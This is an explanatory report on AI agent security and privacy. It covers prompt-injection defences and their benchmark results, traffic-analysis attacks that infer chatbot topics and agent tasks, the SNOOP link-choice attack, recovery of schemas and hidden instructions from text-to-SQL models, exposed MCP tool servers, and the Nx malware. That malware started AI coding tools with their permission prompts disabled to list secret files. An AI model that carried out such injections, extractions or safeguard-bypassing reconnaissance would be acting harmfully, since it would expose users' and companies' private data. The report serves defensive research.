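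The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run code. The proof checker Lean verified it, along with the correctness of the interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee depends on developers labeling data sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive tools.

Programs can mark untrusted data as trusted with an explicit `endorse` command. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, although it can let an attacker influence what the agent does. If an agent endorses only a choice among five email categories, that influence is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

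### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori tries its plan on artificial data and retries until the plan works. It runs the plan on the real account only after that, so errors during the retries can't reveal anything about the account.

The test combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded. The comparison with CaMeL used two of the models.

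| Agent | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack figures for CaMeL include only runs that finished. The completion rates come from just 16 different tasks, so their 95 percent margins are wide, at about 19 percentage points for Randori with GPT-5.2 and 27 for CaMeL with policy checks. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so stricter checking may explain part of CaMeL's lower score.

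Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request, and Randori's plan had endorsed the file. Blocking the endorsement stops the attack but also prevents the agent from paying a genuine bill. Without any endorsements, the completion rate fell from 75 to 62.5 percent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5.

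For about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, a plan for the user's task would never include the tool calls that the attack needed. Writing the plan before reading untrusted text is generally enough to defeat these attacks. Only 423 of the 1,296 runs tested the remaining, harder combinations.

AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, not what an observer could infer from the agent's calls. The two successes therefore don't measure how often implicit flows leak information. The evidence that Randori limits those leaks comes from the theorem.

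### When labels follow data but not decisions

Dongol's analysis allows for useful disclosures by judging an agent against a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent passes if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart through an injection, the attacker could also tell them apart by choosing some input for the reference agent. The meeting assistant passes if all an injection can do is make it send the calendar, because a genuine meeting request would reveal the same thing.

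An agent can meet this standard while revealing more in each run than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker only whether one guess at a secret number is correct, but an injection makes the real agent send the whole number. The real agent still passes, because the attacker could already distinguish any two numbers with the reference agent by guessing one of them.

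Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check 25 small example agents, including three built on the two-model pattern. In each, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes and an email from the attacker. An honest answer would depend only on the email.

| What the agent does | Does the monitor check labels? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the quarantined model's reply to the attacker | No | Leaks, because an injection can make the model quote the notes |
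| Sends the quarantined model's reply to the attacker | Yes | Doesn't leak if refused requests stay hidden, but the monitor also refuses honest replies |
| Sends 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Yes | Leaks, because an injection can make the answer depend on the notes |

In the last example, the labels correctly mark the quarantined model's answer as private, because the model read the notes, and the numbers 1 and 0 as public, because they are constants in the plan. The monitor allows either message. If an injection makes the model choose 1 only when the notes contain a particular fact, the message reveals whether they contain it. Explicit secrecy, the guarantee that FIDES provides, permits this because the agent never copies private data into the message.

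The labels in these examples correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. Its strict mode, which Dongol left for future work, is designed to prevent this leak by also accounting for the decision between 1 and 0. In this example, stricter labels would make both messages private, so the monitor would have to refuse honest answers too. A simpler solution is to give the quarantined model only the email, since it doesn't need the notes to answer honestly.

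## What can someone watching an agent's traffic learn?

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as an agent, or an employee of its internet provider, usually can't read what the agent sends because web services encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). But TLS leaves the size, timing and direction of each packet visible. Researchers have used these to infer what people ask chatbots, which agents they use and what kind of task a team of agents is working on.

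### What encryption leaves visible

A message encrypted with modern TLS is typically longer than the original by a fixed number of bytes. If one message in ordinary English is three characters longer than another, its encrypted version is also three bytes longer.

This matters for chatbots because many services stream a reply one token at a time, sending each token as soon as it is ready. A token is a word or part of a word. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that begins "I need more details about your rash." An observer who subtracts the constant from each packet's size gets the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1. "Need" counts as five because the token includes the space before it. Some services resend the whole reply so far with every new token, so the observer subtracts each message's size from the next.

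Tool calls add their own patterns to the traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the encrypted traffic between users and cloud-based agents. An agent that made an image streamed a description, paused while the image tool ran, then sent a large burst of data. A web search produced one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary. Traffic from plain conversation looked fairly uniform.

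The method for exploiting patterns in encrypted traffic comes from website fingerprinting, which goes back to at least 2002. An attacker visits a list of websites many times, records the packets and trains a classifier to recognise each site. The attacker then records a victim's encrypted traffic and uses the classifier to identify which site it most resembles. This can work even over Tor, a network designed to hide which sites people visit. Attacks on chatbots and agents follow the same steps, but the classifier is trained to recognise topics, models or tasks.

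Reference passing removes some of this information. If every reference has the same length, the planner's traffic no longer shows whether a document has one page or a hundred. But the gateway still has to send the document to the tool or hosted quarantined model that needs it. The order and timing of the calls also remain visible.

### Reading chatbots' replies

A huge number of sentences can fit the same token lengths. Weiss and colleagues counted 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so a sentence with one blank for each can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. They narrowed the choice by training a language model on GPT-4's replies, which often use stock phrases. One version of the model guessed the first sentence from its token lengths, and another guessed each later sentence from its token lengths and the previous guess.

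On 10,000 test replies, the attack reconstructed 27 percent of first segments, usually a sentence each, with high accuracy and inferred the topic of 53 percent. Weiss and colleagues gave slightly higher headline figures, 29 and 55 percent, in a preprint that March. The first-segment figures are often quoted for whole responses, but the correct figures for those are about 9 and 38 percent. When the replies concerned topics outside the training data, the attack inferred the topic of only 28 percent of first segments.

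A reconstruction can get the topic right and still contain a serious mistake. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning scored close enough to the original's on an automatic measure, using a threshold they chose after surveying 100 people. One reconstruction that counted as successful changed a sentence about alcohol's effect on the liver into one about its effect on sleep. Someone spying on a patient would have learned that alcohol came up but been wrong about the illness.

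Most of the companies that Weiss and colleagues contacted fixed the problem within a month. Cloudflare, for instance, began adding text of random length to each message.

In the next major attack, *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and timing, without trying to reconstruct the words. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each up to 100 times to 28 models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the classifiers on wordings that weren't in the training data.

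The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models, where chance is about 50 percent. Some services were vulnerable even though they sent several tokens together. The classifier scored about 99 percent for two Qwen models that averaged 4.4 tokens per message. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models were harder to attack, with classifier scores between 71 and 84 percent.

Few conversations concern money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every one on that topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

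The test was too small to establish this. For four of those models, the projected precision drops from 100 to 10.5 percent when the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm would explain the drop if the test used about 2,340 of the Quora questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,340 is 4.27 in 10,000. For each target conversation, the attacker would then make an average of 0.5 correct flags and 4.27 false ones, and 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5 percent.

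A test of that size with no false alarms can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 780. At that rate, if an attacker caught a fifth of the target conversations, less than 2 percent of the conversations they flagged would be real targets. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, also cautions that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

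Watching one person for months could make the attack more reliable. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1 in 2,340 and the classifier catches half of the target conversations. Someone who asks about money laundering in ten conversations would trigger about five flags, but someone with 100 ordinary conversations would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering two. This assumes false alarms are independent, but an accountant who often asks about tax law might trigger them repeatedly.

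McDonald and Bar Or collected their data before providers responded. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text of varying length, to each streamed message. Microsoft's Azure service copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Other providers declined to make changes or didn't reply. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

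Random text hides token lengths but not timing, which can also depend on what a model is writing. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger groups. A study summarized in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Depending on the decoding method, the attack was right 78 to 100 percent of the time when the model's randomness was set low, and 24 to 99.6 percent of the time when it was set higher. A random guess would be right 2 percent of the time.

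### Identifying agents and their tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell which agent someone was using. They wrote prompts that made each of 50 agents use its main functions, since an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question looks like any other chatbot. They then divided the traffic into short time slices and trained a neural network, AgentPrint, on the number of packets and amount of data in each slice.

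AgentPrint identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. AgentPrint was right 86.7 percent of the time, while a random guess among 50 agents would be right 2 percent of the time. It also distinguished five types of behaviour, such as searching and generating images, with 94.1 percent accuracy.

The agents a person uses can reveal what kind of work they do. Someone who regularly uses a diagnosis agent and a medical literature agent is probably a doctor or a medical researcher. Zhang and colleagues matched agents' functions to a US database of occupations and grouped the occupations into 12 categories. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, the correct category was among the attack's top three guesses 73.9 percent of the time. Three random guesses would include the correct category 25 percent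 of the time if the categories were equally common. Accuracy fell to 58.9 percent when the simulation covered all 923 occupations.

For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. This test used the participants' preferences among agents, so it is stronger evidence that agents are linked to occupations than that an eavesdropper could follow real people for months.

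In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a larger collection of traffic in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten models, for 60,000 interactions. A classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the ten models), compared with 10 percent by chance.

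The most useful clue was the size of bursts, or runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Burst size alone revealed an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one model among ten. Total response size revealed much less, and a classifier that used only this was right 23 percent of the time.

Identifying the model may not harm the user, but the same traffic also revealed what kind of prompt the user sent. Using only the response traffic, a classifier sorted new prompts into six categories, including code generation and logical reasoning, with about 67 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent by chance. It often confused code with mathematics, perhaps because both produce long, structured answers.

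The collection also includes 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on tasks such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and answering clinical questions. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents, and had to identify which of ten categories the task belonged to.

| What the observer used | Agents that talk to one another directly | Agents that report to a central planner |
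|---|---|---|
| All features of all agents' traffic | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents' traffic, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic from up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Traffic from one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Nothing (random guess) | 10% | 10% |

The second row matters most for a reference-passing design because, even if references hid the sizes of all the data, an observer could still identify the task from the rhythm of requests and replies more than half the time in this test. The rows with fewer agents show that the observer doesn't need to see the whole system to do this.

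The test conditions favoured the attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open models on their own server, and all the agents in the teams used the same 3-billion-parameter model. They recorded the agents' traffic inside that server, so delays and other programs' data on the internet could not disturb it. Commercial services run much larger models and serve many users at once, which could make timing less regular.

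### Seeing where an agent goes

When an agent searches the web, an internet provider can often see the domain of each site it visits, such as `plannedparenthood.org`, because the computer sends the domain unencrypted when looking up the site or opening the connection. TLS encrypts the rest of each page's address.

A research agent may visit dozens of sites to answer one question, while people visit a few at a time. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) recorded an average of 65 to 144 domains per query, depending on the agent and the questions. They gave GPT-4o a list of domains, with their times and data sizes, and asked it to reconstruct the user's prompt. They also gave it five examples of other lists with the prompts that produced them.

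GPT-4 scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1 on several aspects. In the main test, they scored 0.77 for the user's goal and 0.735 for the type of source needed, but only 0.52 for meaning, which includes getting the specific subject right. An observer might learn that someone wanted to compare treatments for an illness, but not be sure which illness. On the hardest dataset, the scores for goal and source type fell to about 0.6. Each dataset had only 20 test prompts.

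Jeong and colleagues also tried to build profiles of users from a week of browsing. They recovered up to 19 of 32 traits with high accuracy. However, the users were invented, and a language model wrote each user's questions from five of their traits, which probably made those traits easier to detect than in a real person's searches.

The attack works against agents that run on the user's own computer. Running an agent locally can keep prompts away from a model provider, but it sends the agent's web requests through the user's internet connection. When an agent runs in the cloud, its requests come from the cloud company's network instead. A virtual private network (VPN) would also hide the domains from the internet provider, though not from the VPN company.

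Websites can learn about an agent's task without watching the network. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack called SNOOP that uses the agent's choice of links. The attacker places a link to "additional references" on a page the agent is likely to read. The link leads to the attacker's own site, which offers several topics. The agent chooses the one that suits its task, and the attacker's server records the choice.

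Suppose an agent is investigating why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The attacker's page offers "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms", and the agent picks "Biological Mechanisms". The next page offers "Immune Response" and "Pathogenesis", and the agent picks "Immune Response". The attacker now knows that the agent is researching immune responses, although the agent never sent the attacker any part of the user's question.

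With four choices in a single round, 93.8 percent of the recorded choices matched the agent's real need. Accuracy fell to 50 percent with 16 distinct choices and to 13 percent with 16 overlapping ones. SNOOP therefore uses a series of narrow questions and goes back a step when the agent doesn't respond.

Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three models, on 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 turns of conversation. The attack recovered the main concepts in the questions with an average F1 of 0.89, using about 6.5 rounds per question. It recovered facts about the users in the conversations with an average F1 of 0.80. These averages exclude the 6 percent of question cases and 17 percent of conversation cases in which the agent never fell for the attack.

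A control experiment showed that the information came from the agents' choices. With one agent and model, SNOOP had an F1 of 0.81 on the questions, with failures counted as zero. Replacing the agent's choices with random ones lowered the score to 0.10.

The attacker needs a link on a page that the agent reads. Liang and colleagues ran the agents in advance to find pages they visited early in their searches, then added the link to about 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to control or alter suitable pages without knowing the user's question, and so would probably reach far fewer agents.

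FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planner and checks outgoing calls, barely affected the attack. It lowered the F1 scores by no more than 0.03 and made agents somewhat less likely to act on the attacker's bait. A request for a relevant page contains no secret text and fits the user's task, so FIDES has little basis for blocking it. The leak is an implicit flow, which FIDES doesn't track.

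### Would the attacks work outside the laboratory?

A classifier trained on ten tasks will assign one of those ten labels to any traffic it is given. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues tests only this closed setting. Increasing the number of candidate models from five to 20 lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 92.2 percent, but a real observer may also encounter models that aren't on the list. Zhang and colleagues included unfamiliar agents in one test, and AgentPrint's median F1 stayed above 0.80.

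Moving an attack to a new setting can cause a much larger drop. Liang and colleagues adapted AgentPrint to infer the category of a user's question from encrypted traffic. The adapted attack was right 43 percent of the time on the Stack Exchange questions and 16 percent of the time on the conversations. The attack based on visited domains had an F1 of 0.73 on the questions and 0.08 on the conversations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation may have weakened both attacks.

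Ordinary software can also look like an agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how a company could find unapproved agents on its employees' computers. For some of their test agents, they built a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that doesn't use AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector avoided flagging the twins by identifying the remote service. But many services share a delivery network, and the detector could identify a provider behind one only for the one to five minutes that the computer kept a record of looking up the provider's name.

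Fingerprints also go out of date. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on teams with one structure and tested it on teams with the other, accuracy on the ten tasks fell from 83 to 52 percent. A provider that changes its model, batching or network could unintentionally have a similar effect. Studies of website fingerprinting have also found that laboratory results may not carry over to real traffic. An attacker can collect new training data after each change, but that takes time and money.

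### Padding, batching and cover traffic

Padding adds meaningless data to messages, batching sends several tokens together, and cover traffic adds fake messages. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per message |
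| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The first row comes from Azure's real service, and the other two are simulations. The scores are still far above chance, but a small drop in score can greatly reduce an attacker's precision when the topic is rare. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure. But it was judging its own service, and McDonald and Bar Or note that better attacks could change this assessment.

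Random padding still leaks information, partly because the randomness averages out over many messages. Suppose a service adds 0 to 31 bytes to each message, with every length equally likely. The padding typically varies by about 9 bytes, which hides the length of any one token well. Over 400 messages, though, the average padding varies by only about half a byte, so an observer who knows the scheme can estimate the average token length quite precisely.

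Making every message the same size and sending messages at a fixed rate would hide much more. The service would then have to send data even when there was no new text, and hold text back when the model produced it faster than the fixed rate. Sending the complete reply at once hides the individual tokens without fake messages, but the user has to wait for the whole answer. That wait may matter less for agents, since an agent calling a tool has less need for streaming than a person reading along. An observer could still see the reply's total size and how long it took, unless the service also padded and delayed it.

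In simulations, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tried. The Qwen results show that real services can remain vulnerable with batches nearly that large, so a provider would have to test its own system.

Rewording prompts can also disturb a fingerprint. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around each prompt, the accuracy of model identification fell from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. But they had trained the classifier on the original prompts, and an attacker who knew about the defence could train on reworded ones.

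None of these measures hides which websites an agent visits. Jeong and colleagues tried to obscure this by adding decoy searches and steering agents towards sites that cover many subjects. Their defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29 percent, with little effect on the agents' reports.

Liang and colleagues' defence against SNOOP hides which links an agent chooses by having trusted software fetch every link on a page, whatever the user asked. The agent then chooses among the local copies. If it later needs something else, the software mixes that request with random ones. The defence reduced the attack's F1 score on Stack Exchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still found 91 percent of the correct concepts, but only 29 percent of the guesses were right. With the defence, the agents fetched more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long.

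## How do outsiders recover hidden schemas and tool lists?

Someone who can't read an agent's transcript or watch its traffic may still be able to ask it questions. If the agent writes database queries, its replies can reveal most of the table names. Outsiders often don't need to question the agent to learn what tools it has, because many tool servers send a complete list to any program that requests one.

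### Rebuilding a schema from queries

A text-to-SQL system turns a plain question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Some systems show users the query so that they can check it or learn from it. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, tested how much of a schema an attacker could recover from these queries without knowing anything about the database. Their method has four steps:

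1. The attacker sends 50 opening inputs, a mixture of random characters and questions about how the database is organised.
2. GPT-4 extracts table and column names from the replies and guesses which other tables probably exist.
3. GPT-4 writes 30 questions designed to fill the gaps, and the attacker sends them.
4. GPT-4 combines all the replies into a schema with tables, columns and data types.

Suppose an early reply contains a query on a `students` table, and GPT-4 predicts that the database also covers courses. A question about which courses students take then produces a query that links `students`, `enrollments` and `courses`, revealing all three names and the ID columns that connect them.

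Klisura and Rios attacked six models on two public collections of databases. Spider has 200 databases with an average of 5.1 tables each. BIRD, which is meant to be closer to real use, has 95 with an average of 7.4. The table gives F1 scores. A column counts as correct only if the attacker also assigns it to the right database table.

| Model attacked | Spider, tables | Spider, columns | BIRD, tables | BIRD, columns |
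|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 0.994 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.497 |
| Llama 2 | 0.978 | 0.877 | 0.969 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.942 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 0.852 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.294 |
| SQLCoder | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.337 |
| T5-Large | 0.746 | 0.369 | 0.600 | 0.144 |

The attack recovered far fewer columns on BIRD, but with GPT-4 its column score rose from 0.352 with 50 opening inputs to 0.458 with 100 and 0.601 with 300.

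The models might have seen Spider and BIRD during training, so Klisura and Rios also created 100 new databases. On these, the table scores for GPT-4 and Code Llama were both above 0.99. But GPT-4 had helped invent the new names, so it could probably guess them more easily than a company's private abbreviations. All the test databases were small, while real ones can have hundreds or thousands of tables. The attack on SQLCoder and T5-Large became noticeably less accurate as the number of tables grew.

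### Why the answers leak

The model writes each query from two inputs, the question and the schema. The attacker chooses the question and reads the query, so only the schema is unknown. The model can't disguise the names, because the database will reject a query that uses the wrong ones. It also usually needs the names to write a working query. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a system's score on a real Oracle database rose from 2.2 percent without schema information to 62.6 percent when software supplied the relevant parts of the schema.

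Klisura and Rios tried telling the models to refuse nonsense, unrelated questions and any request for information about the schema. For GPT-4 on Spider, this worked well against crude attacks:

| What the attacker sent | Table score without the instruction | Table score with it |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request for the schema | 0.474 | 0.035 |
| Random characters only | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| The 50 mixed opening inputs | 0.984 | 0.726 |
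| The opening inputs and 30 follow-up questions | 0.973 | 0.772 |

The instruction failed against indirect questions, probably because many of them resemble the questions the system is supposed to answer. Testing only with direct requests for the schema would therefore greatly overstate how well the instruction protects it.

Hiding the query and showing only the result would remove the attacker's best source, but error messages can still reveal some of the same information. If a system returns "no such column" for one guess and "permission denied" for another, the attacker learns that the second column exists. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, sometimes suggests the closest existing column name when a query contains a wrong one. Agents tend to receive such details because they need them to correct their mistakes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the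 standard that connects agents to outside systems, recommends passing tool errors to the model for this reason. The user sees these details only if the agent repeats them.

Later research tested models that receive only part of the schema. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) compared models that saw everything with models that saw only the columns a user's role permitted. The restricted models used forbidden columns much less often, but they rarely refused a forbidden question. Instead, they answered from permitted columns or invented column names. An invented name may match a real column, so the database still has to check permissions when it runs the query. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which software prevents the model from writing a forbidden column name. This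 is guaranteed for single queries within a limited part of SQL, but it doesn't protect against someone who combines the answers to several permitted queries.

### Hidden instructions

The same method can recover other text that a developer puts in a model's prompt. Klisura and Rios tested it on a small chat model that had hidden instructions to play a character. They sent ten random strings, then had GPT-4 write more specific questions based on the replies.

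In one example, the character had one brother and three sisters, loved dogs and lived in Alabama. When asked directly for this information, the model replied only that it valued family. The full attack recovered the love of dogs, Alabama and a large family, but not the number of siblings. On average, the reconstructions scored 0.535 out of 1 for single-word overlap with the hidden text and 0.242 for word-pair overlap. An attacker would therefore often get the gist of the instructions without their exact wording.

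These scores measure how much of a hidden text an attacker recovers, not how often an agent reveals its tools or system prompt to a stranger who asks. They also come from models that are now several generations old, and newer models may leak more or less.

### Asking a server for its tools

An attacker can get the tool list without persuading a model if the server behind it will provide the list directly. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description, input schema and, in some cases, output schema. In one example from the specification, the entry for the `list_users` tool shows that every record it returns contains an ID, a name and an email address. No language model takes part in this exchange, so instructing the model to keep the tools secret has no effect.

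A server can require a login and list only the tools that the caller may use. But the protocol's designers first intended it for local connections, and the original November 2024 specification didn't require remote servers to check who was calling. A March 2025 revision added authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. Authorization is still optional under the July 2026 revision (WorkOS, 2026).

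That revision also requires clients to put the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that gateways can direct traffic without reading the rest of the request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Encryption hides the header from an ordinary eavesdropper, but a company that runs such a gateway can easily record which tools people use.

Researchers have repeatedly searched the internet for MCP servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* and Cruz's *It's 2 AM* describe early searches. In 2026, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* reported larger counts. Padilla tested a smaller group of servers for vulnerabilities in *Exposed by Design* (2026), and Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (2026) uses data from a directory of servers.

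| Date | Source | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
| December 2025 | Cruz | About 1,000 | All listed their tools without a login |
| April 2026 | Censys | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) exposed tools without authentication |
| July 2026 | Padilla | 640 | 91.8% of the 414 tested did not use OAuth |
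| December 2026 | Aleinikov | 8,774 | 53% had no authentication |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the researchers counted different things. Goldberg looked for servers that responded to a greeting without a login, so it isn't surprising that all those he checked also listed their tools. Cruz counted only servers without authorization. Zhou and colleagues included protected servers, so their 41 percent is a better estimate of how common the problem is. Padilla's figure is much higher partly because a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. Zhou and colleagues found that about 70 percent of servers lacked OAuth, but 29 percent of all servers used a fixed token or key instead.

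Some servers are open on purpose, such as those Cruz found that provide public documentation. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, telephone numbers and home or business addresses.

Censys sorted servers by purpose, mainly using the names of their tools, without running any of the tools. It counted 1,056 services that appeared to offer database access, 56 for recruitment and personnel work and nine for payments. About 90 had tools with names such as `run_command` or `shell_exec`, which suggest that a caller can control the computer. Names can also mislead. One server advertised what looked like a company's production settings, including many API keys (codes that give software access to other services),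 but Censys concluded it was probably a trap for attackers or a fake set up for testing.

Other people are also searching for MCP servers. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined two weeks of logs from a small web server that had never run MCP. Computers at 49 addresses had sent it correctly formed MCP greetings. Some scanners also looked for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain server addresses and keys. The logs don't show who was responsible or what they would have done with a tool list.

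### Should schemas and tool lists be public?

One response is to assume that attackers already know the schema and the tools, and to rely on access control to protect the data. Costa and colleagues' proof for FIDES, for example, treats tool descriptions as public. Tenable's commercial security scanner gives unauthenticated access to an MCP server its lowest severity rating, "Info", and advises owners to make sure that the access is intended and exposes nothing sensitive (*MCP Server Unauthenticated Access*, 2025). The MCP specification applies similar reasoning to references. On a server with logins, a reference is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's permission every time someone uses it.

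There are good reasons for this view. Many names aren't secret to begin with. Censys found that 42.6 percent of services had the same set of tool names as at least one other service, which often means they run the same software. Secrecy is also weak protection for the rest, since Klisura and Rios needed only about 80 inputs to recover most table names in a small database. With the exposed customer database, the harm came from the missing login, and obscure tool names would not have protected the records from anyone who found the server.

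Restricting access to the data is not enough when a name is itself secret. A table called `acme_takeover_bids` reveals a planned takeover even if nobody can read a row. Klisura and Rios warn that competitors can also learn from a schema about a company's projects and how it collects data. Access control can still help if it covers names as well as values. They recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the current user may see. MCP likewise lets a server vary its tool list based on the caller's permissions.

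Even ordinary names can make a later attack easier. In *MCP Safety Audit*, Radosevich and Halloran (2025) built a program in which AI agents read a server's tools and other features, work out how someone could abuse them and suggest fixes. It produced each report in less than a minute and found the weaknesses the researchers had exploited in their own attacks. They built it for defenders, but an attacker with the same list of tools and features could automate the same analysis.

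This knowledge is useful mainly when access control is flawed. Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested, and 325 in total. They could test only those 119 out of 2,428, so the sample may not be typical, and not every flaw lets an attacker in. Padilla found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in 414 servers, including some that let a caller insert commands into a database query. An attacker who knows the table names can exploit such a flaw more precisely.

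Keeping names private can therefore delay an attacker, though perhaps not for long. An attacker who has to send 80 strange questions is easier to notice than one who requests a tool list once. This helps only if the owner limits the number of questions or checks the logs. Even then, an attacker who spreads the questions over several weeks and accounts may go unnoticed.

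## How do compromised agents use names for reconnaissance?

An attacker who can run software on a developer's computer may find an AI agent already installed there. In August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software. Once installed, the code started any AI coding tool it found and asked for the paths, but not the contents, of files that might contain secrets. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, describes this as the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools for reconnaissance.

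### The Nx attack

The attack began with a flaw in the automated checks on Nx's public code repository that let outsiders run commands there. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a security researcher pointed out the flaw on 21 August, the day it appeared. The Nx team tried to remove it the next day, but the flawed version remained accessible. On 24 August, the attacker used it to steal Nx's token for publishing packages on npm, the registry where developers download JavaScript software.

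Two days later, the attacker published 19 malicious versions of eight packages in about two hours, according to McCarty's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (2025). Kurmi's timeline covers what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | The first malicious version of the main Nx package appears |
| 27 August, 00:30 | A user warns the Nx team |
| 27 August, 00:37 | The attacker publishes the last malicious versions |
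| 27 August, 02:44 | npm removes the malicious versions reported so far |
| 27 August, 03:52 | An owner of the Nx organisation revokes the compromised account's access |
| 27 August, 09:05 | GitHub hides the repositories that contain stolen data |
| 28 August, 20:00 | Researchers report a second wave, which exposes private code |

The main package was dangerous for about four hours, according to the Nx team's account (Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*). The figure of five hours and 20 minutes in some reports includes the time until the owner revoked access. Developers install Nx about six million times a week. Some victims hadn't chosen to install the new version, because an Nx extension for the code editor VS Code automatically ran the latest release to check its version number.

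On macOS and Linux computers, the malware did five things:

1. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords.
2. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with their usual permission requests turned off.
3. It asked the AI tool to save a list of file paths in a text file.
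4. It opened every file on the list and copied the contents.
5. It uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

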